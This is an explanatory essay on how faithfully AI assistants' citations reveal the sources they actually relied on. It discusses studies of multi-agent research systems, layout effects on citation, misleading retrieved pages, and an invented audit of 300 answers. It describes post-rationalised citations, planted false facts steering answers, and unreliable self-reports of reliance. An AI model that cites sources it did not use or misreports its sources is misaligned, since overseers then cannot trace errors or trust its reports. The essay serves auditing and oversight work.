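There is good evidence that overseers see only part of what an assistant reads. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) recorded a GPT-5.4 agent answering 129 everyday questions with web search. The agent retrieved a median of 12 different documents per question and cited a median of six. Someone who opened every cited page would typically still miss about half of the material.

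This account of how overseers use citations is more of an assumption, but the library example shows what could go wrong. Suppose the assistant took 1907 from a local-history blog but cited the photograph of the plaque. The overseer opens the photograph, sees 1907 and moves on. The year is right, but the assistant may also have taken the architect's name and the cost of the building from the blog, which nobody has looked at.

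Tracing fails in a similar way. Suppose someone plants a false year, 1917, on a wiki page and a travel site copies it. The assistant takes the year from the wiki but cites the travel site. The overseer blocks the travel site, and the next day the assistant gives the same wrong year. (Citing only the wiki would be an incomplete fix too, because the travel site could still supply the false year. Tracing works best if the assistant names every source that was sufficient.)

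Suppose one agent reads the date on a worn, hard-to-read plaque as 1907 and writes a note. Another agent copies the note but cites a second photograph of the same plaque. The overseer then counts two independent readings when there was only one. This matters less for facts that the overseer can easily read in both sources, since it can then judge their independence without the agents' help.

### When support is enough

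When a reader only wants a single true answer and checks it, any source that supports the answer will do, even one the model did not rely on. That source may be better to cite than the one the model used, for instance if the model took the year from a forum post and cited the city archive.

The objection doesn't apply to someone responsible for the assistant's future answers, because a supporting citation doesn't predict what the assistant will do when a page contradicts its memory. An assistant could serve both readers by listing the sources it used separately from the sources that are good for checking the answer.

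Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested three open-source research systems and found that in the best of them, citations supported only 58.7% of the sentences that needed one. When support is this low, developers should probably fix it before working on true attribution. True attribution becomes more important as support improves, because a system could eventually reach 100% support by attaching the best-matching source to every sentence, whether or not it used that source.

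### What browsing adds

A page can influence an answer without supplying any fact in it. If a forum post names the library's architect, the assistant may search for the architect, find a biography that gives 1907, and cite only the biography. An auditor who edits the sources and regenerates only the final answer will miss the forum post's influence on the search.

An assistant can also receive two versions of a page from one web address, a screenshot and the extracted text. The screenshot may contain a chart that is missing from the text, which may itself include an image description hidden on screen. A citation that gives only the address doesn't show which version the model used. An overseer who follows the link sees the current page, which may have changed since the assistant's visit. Hirsch and colleagues therefore checked citations against saved copies of the pages, which also avoided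 problems with paywalls.

According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, each web citation includes up to 150 characters of the cited content. A quotation of that length is enough to find a sentence on a page, but not to show which part of a screenshot the model read.

Many research systems also split the work among several agents that pass notes to each other. The agent that writes the final report may never see the original page, so its citations depend on what earlier agents wrote down.

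### Where citation errors enter a research system

In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues tested, searchers condense web pages, researchers write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. To find where an error began, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) starts with a faulty sentence in the report and tests the agent that wrote it:

1. It looks for passages in the agent's input that support the sentence. If they don't fully support it, the error is a hallucination.
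2. It removes the passages without citations. If the rest no longer support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material.
3. It checks whether the agent carried over the citations. The agent may have dropped all of them or kept too few.
4. If the agent passes, the judge repeats the test on whichever agent wrote the supporting passage.

The researchers ran this on 20 research tasks:

| System | Sentences with adequate citations | Errors in the report that began with the orchestrator | Orchestrator's error rate on its own inputs |
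|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | 30.9% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | 16.8% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 92.5% |

About 70% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations. For MS-Agent's orchestrator, 99% were citation errors. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited another agent's notes by number instead of citing the web pages behind them. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model and mostly hallucinated, often by inventing a precise statistic and attaching a source that doesn't contain it.

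The method probably attributes too many errors to the orchestrator. It works backward from the last agent and stops at the first fault, so if a researcher invents a claim and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator. AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of sampled sentences, yet the method traced only 14.8% of the final errors to it. Some of that difference arises because the final report doesn't use every note, but some may come from the stopping rule. The judge's verdicts also matched human ones on only 76% of 50 AI-Q sentences.

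The judge in the second step finds passages by their content, so "relied on" there doesn't mean causal reliance. An orchestrator that wrote a fact from memory would pass if a properly cited note happened to agree. The method can therefore find where support was lost, but not where a fact came from.

AI-Q's searcher, which summarised all the results of a query together, had an error rate of 62.0%, compared with 0.9% to 14.9% for agents that summarised one document at a time. Hirsch and colleagues therefore replaced the researchers' notes with excerpts from single pages. Separately, they told the orchestrator not to use information without citations. On 50 tasks, each change raised the share of adequately cited sentences from about 64% to 70%. The standard errors are around 4 points, so this gain could be due to chance. The excerpts also raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, which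 is somewhat stronger evidence that they help.

### How a document's layout attracts citations

Selvam and Ghosh tested whether layout alone could change how many citations a page receives when several pages support the same fact. This matters because an overseer might assume that the most-cited page had the most influence. From the recorded searches, they took 113 pairs of documents that appeared to support the same fact, and a human reviewer later confirmed 103 of them. A model rewrote one document in each pair twice, once as continuous prose and once with headings, lists or tables, keeping the facts the same. The researchers also swapped the order of the two documents. They left the rest of the recorded conversation unchanged and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again.

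The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version (95% interval 0.20 to 0.84). Neither the total number of citations in the answer nor the number for the other document in the pair clearly changed. In one case, two pages contained the same rule about passport validity, and the rewritten page got no citations as prose but three or four as structured text.

It is less clear whether structure affects whether a page gets cited at all. The chance of at least one citation rose by 4.5 percentage points, but the interval, from −1.4 to 10.4, includes zero. The results also don't give publishers a simple rule to follow, since putting the same words into a list raised the chance of a citation across all pairs but lowered it in a repeated subset.

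A document's position in the search results affected citation less than a simple comparison of citation rates would suggest. The agent cited 85.1% of documents that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place, a gap of 42.3 points. Placing a document above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 points, and in a separate set of 56 pairs the change was 0.0 points. These figures come from different documents, and most of the swaps moved a document fewer than four places, so they don't show exactly how much of the gap is due to position. Much of the gap probably exists because search engines put better pages first.

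Selvam and Ghosh measured how often the model cited each page, but not how much its answers relied on them. The model may have relied more on the structured page, which would make the extra citations accurate. An auditor could test this by changing the shared fact in each layout and checking whether the answer follows the structured page more often. The experiment also used only text. Screenshots preserve a page's layout while extracted text may lose it, so the same page could be cited more often in one form than the other.

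When the researchers regenerated answers from identical inputs, the decision whether to cite a document still flipped 15% of the time. An auditor who edits a source and sees its citation disappear therefore needs to know how often it disappears without the edit.

### Misleading pages and images

Tracing an answer to its source matters most when an assistant has retrieved something false. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) introduces QIMG-7, a benchmark for comparing the harm from misleading text and misleading images. It has 110 factual questions, each in 16 versions that pair accurate or misleading text with an accurate image or one of seven kinds of misleading image. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 1 against trusted evidence.

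GPT-4o mini scored 0.908 when it used both text and images and the text was accurate. With misleading text it scored 0.490, below the 0.77 it scored with no sources. Misleading images had far less effect. Across four methods, misleading text lowered scores by 9.3 to 42.4 points, while misleading images changed the score by at most 2.6 points on average when the text was accurate.

This doesn't show that misleading images are harmless, because the questions could be answered from text and each answer used at most one image. Eletter and colleagues likewise limit their conclusion to tasks where text is the main source. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, by contrast, words drawn on video frames greatly lowered accuracy.

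Their best defence generates one answer from memory, one from the text and one from the text and image, then chooses between them. When the text was misleading, it chose the answer from memory 98.9% of the time. This protects the user from many false claims, but it creates a problem for attribution because the retrieved pages remain in the log even though the answer doesn't come from them. A product using this defence should drop the citations whenever it falls back on memory. The answer from memory can also be wrong. In one case, it contained false biographical details and the judge still gave it full marks.

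### What developers promise

Even within one company's documentation, a citation can mean either that a source supports the text or that the model relied on it. OpenAI's *Web search* describes markers that show the places in a response "where those sources were used". OpenAI's *Citation Formatting*, a guide for developers, suggests telling the model to cite only sources that "directly support the cited text". It also suggests citing every source that materially supports a statement, which helps readers check the statement but doesn't show which of those sources the model used.

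One optional instruction in that guide is to take more than half of the citations from widely recognised outlets. If a model took a fact from a blog and then found it again in a newspaper, this instruction would favour citing the newspaper. Readers may get better sources as a result, but the citations become a less accurate record of where the answer came from.

In its citation documentation, Anthropic promises that cited passages support the claims, but elsewhere its wording suggests that the model also relied on them. Its page on search results describes citations on text that Anthropic expects to "draw on your content", and when it announced the feature, it promised citations for claims "derived from the source material". The guarantee it gives is only that citations contain valid pointers to the documents. This rules out invented references but not post-rationalisation, in which the model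 cites a passage it did not use to reach its answer.

Some of what the model reads can't be cited. Developers can give each document a title and background notes, which Anthropic passes to the model but excludes from citations. If the answer is a year that appears in the title, the model can get it from the title but cite only a sentence in the document.

Behaviour guidelines don't show whether a model truthfully reports its sources either. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced in August that the Model Spec, the company's guidelines for models, had a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The announcement doesn't mention citations, and it describes the Spec as covering "intended model behavior", so an overseer would still have to test whether a model behaves as intended.

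### Pages opened and pages used

OpenAI's search tool can return a log of the assistant's searches, the pages it opened and its searches within those pages. A complete log can prove that a citation is false, because a page that the assistant never retrieved can't have influenced the answer in that run. But a retrieved page may have had no influence, so the log can't prove that the assistant relied on it.

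If the log lists only the sources retrieved, it doesn't show how much of each one the model read. OpenAI lets developers choose how much material from the search results reaches the model, and the amount can affect how well the cited sources support the model's claims. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested this with a small model that wrote research briefs. When the model saw 400 characters of each retrieved paper, the cited papers supported 45% of its cited claims. When it saw 1,500 characters, they supported 58%.

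To test later what an answer relied on, an auditor needs the exact text and images that the model received, their order, the notes from other agents and the model version. Selvam and Ghosh saved this kind of record, and before each new run their program checked that only the intended part had changed. The record makes the test possible, but the evidence of reliance comes from the new runs.

### Auditing 300 answers

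Suppose an auditor has such records for 300 randomly chosen answers and selects from each answer one statement that cites a single source. In this invented example, 180 statements cite text and 120 cite an image.

The first check is whether the cited source supports the statement. It does not in 52 cases, 18 with text and 34 with images. The auditor confirms these by hand because judge models make mistakes. All 52 citations are unfaithful, regardless of how the model reached its answers.

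The other 248 go on to fact substitution. The auditor first reruns each answer without any edits. In 33 cases the original answer doesn't come back, or it contains no fact that the auditor can change cleanly. For the remaining 215, the auditor puts one false value in the cited source and a different false value in every other copy:

| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Followed the cited source | 131 |
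| Followed another source | 35 |
| Kept the original value | 21 |
| Gave both values, declined or gave something else | 28 |

The citations are doubtful for the 35 answers that followed another source and the 21 that kept the original value. They may still be accurate, because the edits may have changed what the model relied on.

The 131 answers that followed the cited source also need another check. The auditor asks those questions again without any sources, and the model gives the original value in 49 cases. Those 49 stay undecided because the model could have answered from memory in the original run. The other 82 are good evidence that the model relied on the cited source.

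Of the 110 undecided answers, 38 cite an image. The auditor replaces each image with a similar one that doesn't contain the fact, leaves the other sources in place, and asks the question three times. Ten answers change to a different value in all three runs, which is evidence that the model needed the original image. In 6 cases the model declines to answer and in 22 the answer stays the same, so those 28 citations remain undecided.

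| Test | Answers tested | Citations found false or doubtful | Evidence of reliance | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support check | 300 | 52 false | 0 | 248 |
| Fact substitution | 248 | 56 doubtful | 82 | 110 |
| Image withholding | 38 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

Finally, the auditor asks the assistant whether each of the 248 supported statements relied on its cited source. Comparing the replies with the test results shows how far to trust them:

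| Test result | Assistant reports reliance | Assistant denies reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reliance (92) | 88 | 4 |
| Doubtful (56) | 47 | 9 |

Of these 148 citations, 62% have evidence of reliance. The share is 65% among the citations the assistant says it relied on, so a "yes" adds almost no information. A "no" is more useful, since 9 of the 13 denials concern doubtful citations. If the assistant also denies relying on 8 of the 100 undecided citations, the auditor should check those 8 first, but should not count them as false just because of the denial.

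The auditor can report that 17% of the citations are false because the source doesn't support the statement, with a 95% interval of about 13% to 22%. At most 83% can be faithful, or 64% if all the doubtful ones are false. The tests found direct evidence of reliance for 31%, but this doesn't estimate the share that is faithful. About half of the undecided cases involve facts that the model could recall without sources, so the tests could easily have missed reliance there.

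Image citations failed the support check in 28% of cases, compared with 10% for text, so this assistant's overseers should open cited images themselves. They also shouldn't rely on a citation alone to trace an error. If they suspect a page, they can run a substitution test on only the saved copy of that page. If the answer doesn't change, the same error may also be in another source or in the model's memory.
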